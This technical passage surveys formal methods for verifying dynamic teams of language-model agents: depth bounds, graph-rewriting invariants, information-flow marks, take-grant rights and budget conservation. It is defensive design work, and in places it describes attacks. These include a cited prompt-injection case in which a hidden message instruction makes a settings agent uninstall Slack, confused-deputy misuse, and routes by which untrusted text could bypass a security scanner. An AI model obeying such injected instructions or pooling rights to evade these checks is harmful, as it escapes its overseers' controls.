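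*On Depth-bounded Message Passing Systems* notes that general reachability, the question of whether a system can reach an exact structure, is undecidable for depth-bounded systems. Ong (2015), in *Typing Depth-Bounded Pi-Terms*, states that it is undecidable even at depth one. So no algorithm can decide for every depth-bounded team whether it can return to exactly its five original agents with every Helper gone.

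It can also be hard to tell whether a system is depth-bounded. According to *Using Session Types for Reasoning About Boundedness in the Pi-Calculus* (2017), an algorithm can test whether a particular bound k holds, but none can decide in general whether such a bound exists. D'Osualdo and Ong offer a practical alternative, an analysis that assigns every channel a place in a hierarchy, for instance with servers above clients and clients above data, and checks that no step can break this order. A program can find a suitable hierarchy automatically. Every system the analysis accepts is depth-bounded, but it also rejects some depth-bounded systems.

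### Checking a few sizes to settle all of them

Some systems have a *cutoff*, a number of agents such that checking the system at that size settles every larger size. E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved cutoff results in 1995 for processes that pass a token around a ring.

A simple version of the release team shows how a cutoff can arise. Suppose each Helper sends the Coder one report, either "done" or "failed", then stops, and affects the team in no other way. Suppose also that the five original agents together have 50 possible states. The shortest run to a forbidden state never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 49 steps and uses at most 49 reports. If a team with 49 Helpers cannot reach the forbidden state, no larger team can. The argument fails if Helpers also exchange messages with one another, because a run might then need many more Helpers to reach the forbidden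 state.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, established a cutoff for a class of multi-agent systems and for properties about time and what agents know. They built the method into the model checker MCMAS and demonstrated it on a robotics example. Checking can still be slow even with a cutoff, as Delpy and colleagues note, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents up to the cutoff.

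In these systems, the number of agents is arbitrary but stays the same during a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues later studied *open* multi-agent systems, in which agents join and leave. For safety properties, a check that covers every starting number of agents can often cover open systems too. Only finitely many agents can have joined by the time a violation occurs, so a model can include them all from the start as inactive agents and activate each one when it joins. This doesn't work for liveness properties, because new agents may keep joining throughout an infinite run.

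*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) takes another approach to systems with an unbounded number of agents. It uses a solver for logical formulas that also handles data such as numbers. This could be useful for the release team, where a Helper's budget matters as well as its state.

### Depth caps in the release team

Suppose that each agent has finitely many states, that agents can spawn others down to five levels below the Orchestrator, and that messages pass only between parents and children. A simple path through this tree can climb at most five levels and descend at most five, so it has at most ten parent–child links. The team is therefore depth-bounded, even if each agent can have unlimited children. With Claude Code's default of three layers, the limit is six links.

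This argument requires each agent to hold only a fixed number of channels at a time. If a parent had a separate channel to each child, and the number of children had no limit, it would have to store an unlimited number of channel names, so it would not be finite-state. Instead, all the children can send to one mailbox and include a reply channel with each message. The parent answers on that channel and then discards it, as the server does in the example by Wies and colleagues.

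A few extra connections, such as the direct channel from the TestRunner to the Committer, do no harm because they lengthen paths by at most a fixed amount. Unrestricted channels between siblings can lengthen them without limit. If each new Helper gets a channel to the previous one, a thousand Helpers form a chain of 999 links, although all of them are at the same level of the spawn tree. *A Type System for proving Depth Boundedness in the pi-calculus* (2015) notes that programmers commonly build lists and queues this way, from private channels that point to the next item. Once such chains can grow without limit, they can store the counters that make the general problem undecidable.

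Keeping all agents close together is also not enough. If every Helper has a channel to every other, any two are one link apart, but a simple path can still visit all of them. *Parameterized Verification of Coverability in Well-Structured Broadcast Networks* (2018) draws the same distinction for networks of broadcasting processes, and proves that coverability is decidable when the length of simple paths is bounded. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool can write to any other named agent in the session, so Claude Code's depth cap alone does not make the system depth-bounded. If siblings have to communicate, one shared channel keeps simple paths short, as long as they don't use it to exchange private channels.

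Waiting for all children also causes difficulty, because it breaks the rule that extra agents never prevent a step. One more unfinished child keeps the parent from finishing. For example, in an interactive Claude Code session, a subagent that has started background subagents waits for all their results before it finishes. A model can avoid the problem by letting the parent finish at any time. The model then includes some runs that can't happen, so the checker may raise false alarms, but a safety proof remains valid. Cancelling all children of one kind is easier to handle. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) proves that coverability stays decidable for trees of bounded height when this kind of cancellation is allowed.

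### The cost of an answer

Even when an algorithm exists, it may be too slow to use. For one level of children, Delpy and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for exponential space, so the hardest cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the description. With two levels, the worst case is at least as hard as problems whose running time grows like the Ackermann function, and the bounds for five levels are far worse. One version of the Ackermann function is defined by a sequence of functions that starts with F₀(n) = n + 1, where each later function applies the one before it n times to n. This gives F₁(n) = 2n and F₂(n) = n · 2^n. The Ackermann function's value at n is Fₙ(n), which already has more than 121 million digits when n = 3.

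The problem becomes much easier if each agent can switch only a limited number of times between communicating with its parent and communicating with its children. Delpy and colleagues call a period in which a process communicates only with its parent or only with its children a *phase*. In their example, a program that collects web links, each process goes through three phases: it receives an address from its parent, hands new addresses to its children and collects their lists, then reports back. For any fixed number of phases, exponential space is enough to decide the problem, however deep the tree is. A Helper that takes a task, delegates parts of it and returns one report also needs three phases. But Claude Code lets a parent correct a subagent during the task, and each correction may add phases. Unless the software limits these exchanges, the check covers only runs that stay within the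 chosen number of phases.

These are worst-case results, and real systems may be much easier to verify. Zufferey (2013) built a tool, Picasso, that computes a description covering every reachable structure and possibly some unreachable ones, and found the descriptions accurate in practice.

A cap on both depth and children makes the model finite, provided that finished agents disappear. OpenClaw has a limit of five levels and by default allows each agent five active children, so a full tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents. If each has ten possible states, there are 10^3,906 combinations. Siblings are interchangeable, so a checker can record only how many are in each state. This reduces 100,000 combinations to 2,002 for a parent with five childless children, but leaves about 10^2,520 for the whole tree. A search would eventually end, but an engineer still needs a coarser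 model or a cutoff to finish it in practice.

### What the finite-state model leaves out

All these results concern agents with a small number of states, but a language model's context of 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^1,000,000 possible contents. To get a usable model of the agents, an engineer has to drop nearly all of that content and assume that an agent may send any permitted message at any time. A safety proof about this model holds for the real team only if the model includes everything the real agents can do.

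*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three ways in which language-model agents break the usual assumptions of coordination calculi: their outputs are random samples, their messages have no formal types, and the meaning of a message can drift over several exchanges. Randomness is the least serious for safety proofs, because the formal model already allows every output. Free text is harder to handle, because the model can treat a test report as "pass" or "fail" only if ordinary code reads that value from a fixed field. Drift doesn't appear in the model, so a checker cannot detect that the Helper is now fixing a different bug from the one in the report.

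Agents can also pass channels to each other in free text. In Claude Code, an agent's identifier is enough to address it, so a Helper that mentions another agent's identifier in its report may give the agent that reads it a connection that is missing from the model. The proof about short paths then doesn't apply unless the software checks each message against a list of permitted connections.

A limited search of preprints up to late 2026 found none that applied parameterised verification to language-model agents. AgentProof, a tool described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, checks safety policies against a workflow graph, so it can't run until that graph exists. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had extended model checking from classical multi-agent systems to the rules by which language-model agents negotiate. The paper's software checks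 individual messages at runtime because exploring the full state space would be too slow for a live system.

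## Proving that an invariant survives every permitted change

A model checker explores the structures a system can reach, and this search can become slow or endless when agents start other agents. The inductive method instead examines the rules for changing the structure. The release team may pass through infinitely many structures, but the gate, the ordinary software that grants or refuses the team's requests, applies only a few rules. If the team's first structure satisfies an invariant, and no rule can turn a structure that satisfies it into one that doesn't, then the invariant holds after any number of changes, including in structures that nobody has listed.

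### Structures as graphs and changes as rules

The method represents a structure as a graph. The nodes are agents and anything else that matters to the invariant, such as monitors or code changes. The edges have types, for instance "is the parent of" or "can send text to". A *rewriting rule* consists of two patterns, and wherever the left pattern occurs in the graph, the rule may replace it with the right one. A *side condition* limits where a rule applies. The release team needs three kinds of rule:

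- *Spawn* finds an agent and adds a new one, with an edge from parent to child and a channel in each direction.
- *Remove* deletes a node and all its edges.
- *Rewire* adds or deletes an edge between two existing nodes.

The proof assumes that any rule may apply at any time, wherever its left pattern occurs.

In *TacoMAS* (2026), a language model regularly proposes adding agents, removing agents that contribute little, and changing the channels. A budget limits the number of edits in each update. This keeps the team stable but doesn't protect an invariant, because a single edit can break it.

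Checking such rules in advance is an idea from the 1990s. Le Métayer's *Software architecture styles as graph grammars* (1996) defined an architectural style as a *graph grammar*, a set of rules that generates every architecture of that style. In the paper's main example, a manager connects any number of clients to any number of servers, and a separate coordinator program uses rewriting rules to add and remove clients while the system runs. Hirsch, Inverardi and Montanari (1999) credit Le Métayer with first proposing to define styles this way.

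Le Métayer's algorithm checks before the run that the coordinator's rules always keep the system's structure within the style. It works backwards through the grammar to find the smallest surroundings in which the left side of a coordinator rule fits the style, then tests whether the right side fits the same surroundings. The check fails if the programmer forgets the link on which a new client sends its requests. Le Métayer compares this to type checking. The grammars are context-free, meaning that each rule expands a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it, so they cannot describe some layouts, such as square grids.

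### Working backwards from a forbidden pattern

Becker, Beyer and colleagues (2006), in *Symbolic Invariant Verification for Systems with Dynamic Structural Adaptation*, start from a list of forbidden patterns instead of a grammar. Their program takes each pair of a rule and a forbidden pattern and does the following:

1. It overlays the rule's right side and the forbidden pattern in every way that makes them share some part.
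2. For each overlay, it undoes the rule to get the structure just before the change.
3. If that earlier structure already contains a forbidden pattern, the case is harmless, because the change did not start from a safe structure. Otherwise, unless a rule with higher priority would have applied first, the program reports a counterexample.

For example, the release team might forbid agents from approving changes that they wrote. The forbidden pattern is an agent and a change joined by two edges, "wrote" and "approves". One rewire rule adds an "approves" edge. Undoing it leaves an agent that wrote the change but does not approve it. That state is allowed, so the rule can break the property. This counterexample also suggests the repair, which is to apply the rule only if the agent has no "wrote" edge to the change. Becker and colleagues mention that Heckel and Wagner used this backward step in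 1995 to generate such side conditions automatically, although the method sometimes adds conditions that have no effect.

The case study came from RailCab, a research project on autonomous rail shuttles that save energy by travelling in close convoys. A collision is a pattern of two shuttles on the same short piece of track. Because a shuttle can physically run into a stationary one, the model includes a rule for this, and the proof has to show that the control rules never let it happen. With eight rules and 19 forbidden patterns, there were 152 pairs to check. On a 933 MHz computer, a direct implementation checked them in 34 minutes. A second version took 5 minutes by representing many overlays at once as a logical formula. On the hardest pair, the direct implementation took 744 seconds and the second version took 11.2.

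The proof covers any number of shuttles on any track network that initially contains no forbidden pattern. For comparison, Becker and colleagues ran a model checker on a single network of 15 tracks. The check took 2 minutes with three shuttles, 7 with four and 55 with five, and was intractable with more.

The inductive method can also raise false alarms. A property may hold in every structure the system reaches and still fail the check, because the check includes structures that satisfy the property but never occur. The usual remedy is to prove a stronger invariant. The shuttle model passed only after Becker and colleagues added a rule that no shuttle heads for an occupied track without coordinating with the shuttle there, along with limits such as one position per shuttle. Another remedy, *k-induction*, assumes that several consecutive structures satisfied the property, which excludes more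 of the structures that never occur.

### The spawn graph stays a tree

Every agent except the Orchestrator should have exactly one parent, and the chain of parents should always lead to the Orchestrator. At the start, the Orchestrator counts as the parent of the other four.

Spawning preserves this property because the new agent has one parent and no children. Rewiring a channel also preserves it because the parent edges don't change. Removal can break it. For example, if the gate removes the Coder while two Helpers are still working, the Helpers lose their parent. The simplest side condition is that the gate may remove only agents without children. A more flexible condition lets the gate remove an agent with children after moving each child to its grandparent.

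If a rule for moving children allowed any agent to become the parent of any other, the Coder could become a child of its own Helper, and the two would form a loop cut off from the Orchestrator. Loops can have any length, so no finite list of forbidden patterns covers them all. The gate therefore enforces a stronger invariant that rules out every loop. It numbers the agents in order of creation and requires every parent to have a lower number than its child, which it can check one edge at a time. A loop is then impossible because the numbers would have to keep falling from child to parent and still return to the starting number. Moving a child to its grandparent always satisfies the condition.

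A proof in *WeaveMX* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, uses time in the same way. Every edge in the record of a run leads to a later moment, so the record cannot contain a loop.

A formal specification doesn't help verify an invariant if the model checker never tests it. *UFO3* (2025) specifies an orchestrator that assigns tasks to devices, with the invariant that the task graph has no loops. But for model checking, the specification replaces the test for loops with the constant TRUE and turns edits to the graph into steps that do nothing. The check could therefore never find a loop, although the paper describes safety as "still meaningfully exercised".

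### Every agent reports to a live monitor

The forbidden pattern is an agent without a reporting edge to a running monitor. Spawning breaks the invariant if the gate creates the agent first and connects it later. Making the reporting edge part of the spawn rule fixes this, because the child then gets its parent's monitor in the same step. No further test is necessary, since the invariant already guarantees that the parent's monitor is running.

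Removing an agent is harmless, but the gate may remove a monitor only if no agent reports to it. When an agent changes monitors, the rule has to replace the old edge with the new one in a single step.

A monitor can also crash. Nobody requests a crash, so no side condition can prevent it. Becker and colleagues point out the same limit for shuttles, whose physical movements an engineer cannot restrict by adding a condition to a rule. The model therefore has to include the crash as a rule, and the invariant has to be weakened to require only that an agent without a live monitor cannot act. The gate can enforce this by blocking that agent's tool calls.

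### Writer and approver are different agents

The rule that appoints an approver now has a side condition, but an agent can still complete the forbidden pattern by becoming the approver first and editing the change afterwards. So the rule that adds a "wrote" edge needs the matching condition that the agent does not approve the same change. Spawning an agent preserves the property because a new agent has neither written nor approved anything, and removing one preserves it because removal only deletes edges.

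The Coder can satisfy this invariant and still defeat its purpose by writing a change, spawning a Helper and telling the Helper to approve it. The writer and the approver are then different agents, but one controls the other. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) models the power to approve separately from the ability to send messages or request actions. It assigns that power to independent credential holders, who need not correspond one-to-one to agents. In the release team, all Helpers could inherit the Coder's credential when they start, and the invariant could require the writer and the approver to hold different credentials. The forbidden pattern remains small, consisting of a writer, an approver, a change and one credential that both agents hold.

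### No untrusted text reaches the Committer except through the Security scanner

Untrusted text is anything an outsider may have written, such as a customer's bug report, and it may contain instructions aimed at the model. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes one agent for text messages and another for system settings. The user asks the messaging agent to read a new message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The messaging agent forwards the instruction. Because the settings agent is already allowed to change settings, a link between the two agents is enough for the attack to work without any new rights.

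In the release team, this property fails at the start because the Coder reads bug reports and sends its results to the Orchestrator, which can send text to the Committer. Before starting the induction, the engineer has to replace the Orchestrator's channel to the Committer with one from the Security scanner, so that merge requests pass through the scanner.

Untrusted text can also reach the Committer by two other routes. The first is the direct channel from the TestRunner, which looked like an improvement earlier but can carry text that the Orchestrator sends to the TestRunner. This channel is safe if ordinary code limits it to the identifier of a change and "pass" or "fail". The second is the working branch, which all five agents may read, so the Committer should read only versions that the scanner has released.

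Even after these repairs, one new channel can break the property. Suppose the team has a Notes agent that sends release notes to the Committer and receives no untrusted text. If the gate opens a channel from the Coder to the Notes agent, bug reports can reach the Committer. No agent's model, instructions or tools have changed, and neither have the Committer's own channels, so a review of the Committer would find nothing wrong.

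Spawning can also break the property if the Committer starts a Helper that reads web pages and reports back. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes the reverse problem for confidential data, where each new agent is another party a secret can reach.

The backward search does not work here because it needs a finite list of forbidden patterns, and untrusted text could reach the Committer directly or through any number of other agents. Instead, the gate can search the whole graph before it opens a channel from agent A to agent B. It blocks the channel if untrusted text can reach A and text from B can reach the Committer, in both cases without passing the scanner. This search is fast even for thousands of agents, but the gate needs a complete list of channels.

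Even this search misses some violations, because agents remember what they have read. Suppose a Helper reads a bug report, loses its access to bug reports, and then gets a channel to the Committer. The graph never contains a complete path from the bug reports to the Committer, but the Helper can still pass on what it read. Le Métayer observes that removing links or entities decreases the flow of information in a system. This is true of future flow, but removing a link doesn't erase what is already in an agent's context.

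Both problems disappear if the gate marks every agent that may have read untrusted text as *exposed* and never removes the mark. Three conditions are then enough:

- Every agent that reads text from outside is exposed.
- If an exposed agent other than the scanner has a channel to another agent, that agent is exposed too.
- The Committer is not exposed.

Untrusted text passes only through exposed agents until it passes the scanner, so it can reach the Committer only through the scanner. Each condition concerns at most two agents, and the gate can check it locally. The gate may open a channel from A to B if A is unexposed, A is the scanner, or B is already exposed. A child inherits its parent's mark, and only exposed parents may start agents that read outside text.

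Marks of this kind are a form of *information-flow control*, and they tend to spread until they block useful work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this "label creep" in a simulation without language models. They ran random tasks of 20 tool calls on teams of five agents and counted the calls that the sensitive label affected. When four calls in each task introduced sensitive data, the percentage of calls affected was about five points higher in a star-shaped team, which sends everything through a central orchestrator, than in a team with exactly the direct channels its task needed. A fully connected team had no such excess, but it has the most channels to watch and is not depth-bounded.

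Gregory and colleagues conclude that a good layout reduces the spread but cannot prevent it, so some component has to be able to remove labels. In the release team, the scanner does this, but it is also a language model, and a cleverly worded instruction may get past it. The proof guarantees only that untrusted text goes through the scanner before it reaches the Committer.

### Two changes at the same time

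Suppose the gate searches the graph before each change, and the team also includes a Relay, an agent that forwards messages and has no channels yet. Two requests arrive together, one for a channel to the Relay from a Helper that has read bug reports, and the other for a channel from the Relay to the Committer. Each request is harmless on the old graph, where the Relay has no other channels. If the gate checks both requests before it carries out either, it approves both, and bug reports can then travel from the Helper through the Relay to the Committer. If it finishes handling one request before checking the other, it refuses the second.

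Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure *stale authorization*. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each ask to spend 1 more. Both checks pass, and the team spends 11 credits in total. Peng and Wu require every concurrent run to be equivalent to one in which each action is authorised against the state immediately before it takes effect.

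A single lock achieves this, because the gate then finishes one change before it checks the next. Peng and Wu object that unrelated actions would have to wait, and their system protects only the data that a decision depends on. Their approach helps less with paths, because the decision to allow a channel from the Helper to the Relay depends on every channel that leads onward from the Relay. A single lock is probably acceptable for structural changes, since the graph search takes far less time than a model needs to write the request.

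The gate can also check requests in parallel and discard outdated approvals. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) does this for the graph of goals that an agent creates as it plans. Each approval names the revision of the graph that the checker examined, and every accepted edit creates a new revision. In the release team example, both requests might pass against revision 7. Opening the channel to the Relay then creates revision 8, so the other approval expires, and that request fails when the gate rechecks it.

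Zhu and Wang prove that their system stays within the user-approved task if every protected action passes through the gate, the formal model covers the effects of those actions, and the system updates the revision and carries out the change in one indivisible step. In 48 test cases where the plan drifted beyond the approved task, the system allowed no forbidden state. It also completed all 48 matching harmless cases.

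*CoAgent* (2026) also treats equivalence to a serial order as the ideal for concurrent agents, but lets the language model dismiss conflicts that don't matter to its plan. Although this can save work when two agents use the same files, it would replace the proof of an invariant with the model's judgement.

Restricting the rules can make the coordination unnecessary. If each agent's exposed mark is fixed when the agent starts, the test for a new channel depends only on two marks that never change, so no other change can make its result outdated. The gate then rejects the channel from the exposed Helper to an unexposed Relay, whatever else is happening. This restriction makes the team less flexible, because it may need one Relay for exposed agents and another for the rest. In graph rewriting, two steps are *parallel independent* if neither interferes with the other. *Conflict Essences for Transformation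 Rules with Nested Application Conditions* (2026) studies how steps conflict when their rules have complex side conditions.

A single change can also go wrong partway through. In the proof, a rule takes effect all at once, but real software may carry it out as several commands while the agents keep working. Ahrens, Bozga and colleagues give an example in *Reasoning about Reconfigurations of Distributed Systems* (2021), where components in a ring pass a token to their right-hand neighbours. To remove a component that does not hold the token, a program cuts its two links, deletes it and joins its neighbours. If the program cuts the outgoing link first, the only token may still arrive over the incoming link and be lost when the component is deleted. Cutting the incoming link first prevents this. Ahrens and colleagues developed a logic for proving such programs correct for rings of any size,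 and also applied it to networks that rearrange themselves as trees.

### Three classes of properties

These examples suggest a classification by what an engineer has to do to keep a property true.

| Class | Examples from the release team |
|---|---|
| Preserved by construction: the form of the rule excludes a violation | A new agent has exactly one parent and reports to a live monitor |
| Preserved if the gate checks each change against the current structure | The approver did not write the change; no agent still reports to a monitor that is about to go; no new channel lets untrusted text bypass the scanner |
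| Not expressible over the structure | The bug fix is correct; the scanner's verdict is true; the release does what the user wanted |

Whether a property falls into the first or second class depends on the rules. The spawn graph stays a tree by construction if the team never removes agents or changes their parents. Otherwise, the gate has to check each removal and each new parent. Other structural properties, such as limits on the rights and budgets that agents pass on, fall into the same two classes.

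No change to the rules can move a property out of the third class. A graph of agents, channels and rights, like a pi-calculus model, is the same whether the Coder's fix is correct or faulty. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) similarly holds that formal methods can verify the deterministic software around a model but not the model's open-ended reasoning.

The structure can still require evidence about an answer, such as a test result before a merge. The value of that evidence depends on the test. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) calls the remaining uncertainty the "validation gap" and notes that format checks done by ordinary code are highly reliable, while a language model's judgement of whether a fix is correct may be much less reliable.

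*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that splits an overloaded agent into two specialists. Ordinary code rejects the split if either specialist would get a tool that the original agent lacked. The new team then works on the next five tasks in the background, and replaces the old agent only if it succeeds at least as often and is either faster or exposes less sensitive data. In separate tests with splits fixed in advance, success on coding tasks rose from 3.3% to 61.7%, although a random split reached 53.3%. The tool check guarantees that no split gives a specialist a new tool. The trial is weaker evidence because five tasks are a small sample, and a team that fails one task in ten has a 59% chance of completing all five.

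## Limiting authority and budget along a chain of delegation

In computer security, the *safety question* is which agents could ever obtain a given right if every agent passed on whatever the rules allow. The answer helps an engineer decide which delegations the gate should refuse. How hard it is to find depends on how the rules let agents create other agents.

### Who can ever obtain a right

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents authority as an *access matrix*, with a row for every subject (here, an agent) and a column for every subject and object (such as a file). Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject holds over the column's subject or object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the matrix through a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or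 objects. The system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it.

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every such system. In the proof, the matrix simulates a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the computer's memory tape, and a right the subject holds over itself records the cell's symbol. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. When the computation needs more tape, a command creates a subject and makes the last subject its owner. The forbidden right appears only if the computation reaches its final state, so the safety question is as hard as the halting problem.

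The undecidability argument relies on create commands. Without them the matrix cannot grow, so a program could in principle examine every matrix the system can reach. Harrison and colleagues prove that this case is PSPACE-complete, which probably means exponential running time. Capping the total number of agents therefore makes the question decidable but still hard to answer.

However, the question is decidable if every command performs a single operation, even when commands can create agents, and the same paper gives an algorithm for this case. Such a command can create an agent but cannot also connect it to its creator, so one new agent can stand in for all other new agents in the analysis. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects an error in the proof of how hard this case is, and the general undecidability result stands. The single-operation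 algorithm doesn't help with current products, where one tool call typically creates a subagent and connects it to its parent.

A more useful restriction limits which kinds of agent may create which others. In *The Schematic Protection Model*, Sandhu gives every subject a permanent type and fixes in advance which types may create which. The safety question is decidable if these permissions contain no cycles, and in some cases also if a type may create more of itself. Sandhu (1991) notes in *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* that the question is undecidable again with arbitrary cycles. In the release team, the Orchestrator may create Coders and Coders may create Helpers. This is harmless because it contains no cycle, but allowing a Helper to create a new Orchestrator would introduce one.

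### The take-grant model

Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder's take-grant model of 1977 goes further and fixes the commands themselves. It represents the system as a graph in which an edge from A to B lists A's rights over B. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes four rules:

- **Take:** if A holds the take right over B, A may copy any right that B holds.
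- **Grant:** if A holds the grant right over B, A may give B any right that A holds.
- **Create:** an agent may create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** an agent may give up rights that it holds.

Rights can flow in both directions along a take or grant edge, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the Coder holds the take right over the TestRunner and the right to write to the working branch. It looks as if only the Coder can gain from this edge. But if the two cooperate, the TestRunner can get the write right too:

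1. The TestRunner creates a node v, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The Coder takes the grant right over v from the TestRunner.
3. The Coder grants v the right to write.
4. The TestRunner takes that right from v.

In the take-grant model, any group of agents connected by take or grant edges, called an *island*, can share every right that one of them holds. If only agents hold rights, an existing agent can obtain a right only if it or another agent in its island already holds it. Passive objects that hold rights, such as a file of stored credentials, can link islands through certain patterns of edges. According to Bishop, an algorithm can test whether an agent can obtain a right in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though agents may create any number of new nodes.

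For the release team, one test of the starting graph can therefore show that the Coder and the other three agents will never obtain the merge right from the Committer. The test passes if no take or grant edge connects the Committer to another agent and no passive object links their islands. It doesn't cover agents that the Committer creates, so the Committer must not be able to create any.

The test assumes that all agents cooperate in spreading rights. This is sensible for language models, since hidden instructions in a document might persuade any of them to do so. A related test checks whether an agent can get a right that no holder gives away. An agent can do this if it can obtain the take right over a holder, so telling the Committer's model never to hand over the merge right is not enough to keep other agents from getting it.

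The answer is fast because the model can express only simple policies. For example, it cannot express "may merge after the tests pass".

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. A private channel in the pi-calculus is one example. The holder can pass on the full capability or restrict (*attenuate*) it first.

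Combining the name with the permission prevents a fault that Norm Hardy described in 1988 as the *confused deputy*. A deputy is a program that acts for others but has authority of its own. Suppose the login Helper, which may write only in the login directory, asks the Coder to save a patch to a file in the billing directory. The request succeeds because the Coder may write anywhere on the working branch, even though the Helper could not have made the change itself. The settings agent in the previous section, which could be made to uninstall Slack, is also a confused deputy.

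With capabilities, the Helper has to send a capability for the file along with the patch. It has none for the billing directory, so it cannot make a valid request to change files there. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) applies this pattern to language-model agents, on the condition that the agent acts under the token it received and not under standing authority of its own. This condition is harder to meet for a language model than for an ordinary program, because the Coder's model reads the Helper's request as text and may then call the write tool with the Coder's own capability. Ordinary code therefore has to track whose request the Coder is handling and attach the right capability to the tool call.

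### Why no descendant exceeds the root

Attenuation at every delegation limits the rights of every agent in a tree, whatever the tree's size. Let R(a) be the set of all rights that agent a has ever held, and let r be the root agent. If R(child) ⊆ R(parent) for every child, then R(a) ⊆ R(r) for every descendant a of r.

The proof is by induction on the distance from the root. At distance zero, the only agent is r, and R(r) ⊆ R(r). Suppose the claim holds for all agents at distance n. An agent at distance n + 1 has a parent at distance n, so R(agent) ⊆ R(parent) ⊆ R(r). The claim therefore holds at every distance. Like the inductive method in the previous section, this proof doesn't require a list of the agents.

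The root can be any agent. If the Coder cannot merge, neither can its Helpers or their subagents. The definition uses "ever held" because a child may still have a right that its parent passed on and then lost.

The proof depends on three assumptions:

- **Unforgeable references.** An agent cannot make or guess a capability. A password that the model can see doesn't qualify.
- **No other source of rights.** Agents get rights only from their parents. A shared store of credentials breaks this assumption, and so does an outside server that adds a new tool. It also fails if the Coder can edit the file that defines the team's permissions.
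- **No pooling between agents.** A Helper that receives rights from both the Coder and the Committer can exceed either one. Two agents can also pool their rights without exchanging them, by carrying out requests for each other, as the confused deputy does.

Agents in the tree that pool their rights cannot exceed the root's rights, since all of their rights came from the root. But they can get around the tighter limits set further down. If the login Helper and the billing Helper help each other, each can in effect write in both directories.

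### Budgets must be split

The subset rule fails for budgets because spending uses them up, whereas a right to read a file remains after someone uses it and can be copied without harm. Suppose the Orchestrator has 100 units and gives each of two children a limit of 60. Neither limit exceeds the parent's 100, yet together the children can spend 120. A parent therefore has to move units to a child and subtract them from its own balance.

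The correct rule is that an agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children must not exceed its budget. It follows by induction from the bottom of the tree that no subtree spends more than the budget of the agent at its root. An agent without children spends at most its budget. If each child's subtree stays within that child's budget, the total for the parent's subtree is at most the parent's own spending plus the children's budgets, which the rule keeps within the parent's budget. After the release team's two delegations, the Orchestrator, the Coder and the login Helper hold 60, 30 and 10 units, still 100 in total.

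*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves budget conservation for six kinds of resource at once, and its method checks the whole graph before the first model call. If agents can spawn others later, the gate has to apply the same rule at each spawn.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) describes three ways to divide a budget: equally, in proportion to each task's expected difficulty, or according to agents' requests, up to a cap set by a coordinator. A reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, covers unexpected needs. If 12 of 100 units are in reserve, four agents with equal shares get 22 each. When an agent finishes, its unused units return to a common pool.

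In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 projects. The sample is drawn from public reports and cannot show how common overruns are. Eleven entries in the catalogue document the race described in the previous section, in which subagents spend based on an outdated balance. When Khan reproduced the race, the faulty program overspent in all 30 runs, while three correct versions, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent.

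Khan's own version represents a budget as a value in the programming language Rust that a program can move but not copy, so a program that gives the same budget to two subagents doesn't compile. The type prevents duplicate budgets, but the spending cap still depends on estimating the cost of a call before making it. The default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so a call that costs 2 units might require reserving 12, and a Helper with 10 units could not make it. When a provider bills for a model's hidden reasoning, the estimate isn't a reliable upper limit.

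Refunds are another danger, because a request that seems to have failed may still succeed. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments, one for worker A and one for worker B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. The controller treats A as crashed and refunds A's share of the budget, which B uses for a second payment. A's original payment then goes through, so the workers have made three payments on a budget of two.

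Their protocol keeps such a unit in quarantine until the payment service proves what happened, or writes it off permanently. At every moment, the following sum holds:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued

A quarantined unit never becomes spendable again just because time has passed. This can leave money unused, but it preserves the limit. The protocol also covers agents with several parents. If two parents refer a shared agent to the same 10 units, that agent has 10 units, not 20.

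### A delegation token, step by step

Agents on different machines cannot share one program's protected memory, so their capabilities must be sent as data. A *macaroon* is a token whose permissions any holder can restrict but nobody can widen. It uses a keyed hash, H(key, text), which is a short code that only someone with the key can compute and that doesn't reveal the key.

1. **Issue.** The code server has a secret key K. It creates a token with the identifier "branch-7" and the signature s₀ = H(K, "branch-7"), and gives both to the Coder. The token permits writing to the working branch.
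2. **Add a restriction.** The Coder computes s₁ = H(s₀, "login directory only"). It gives the login Helper the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The Helper cannot remove the restriction, because it would need s₀ and cannot work that out from s₁. It can add restrictions of its own in the same way.
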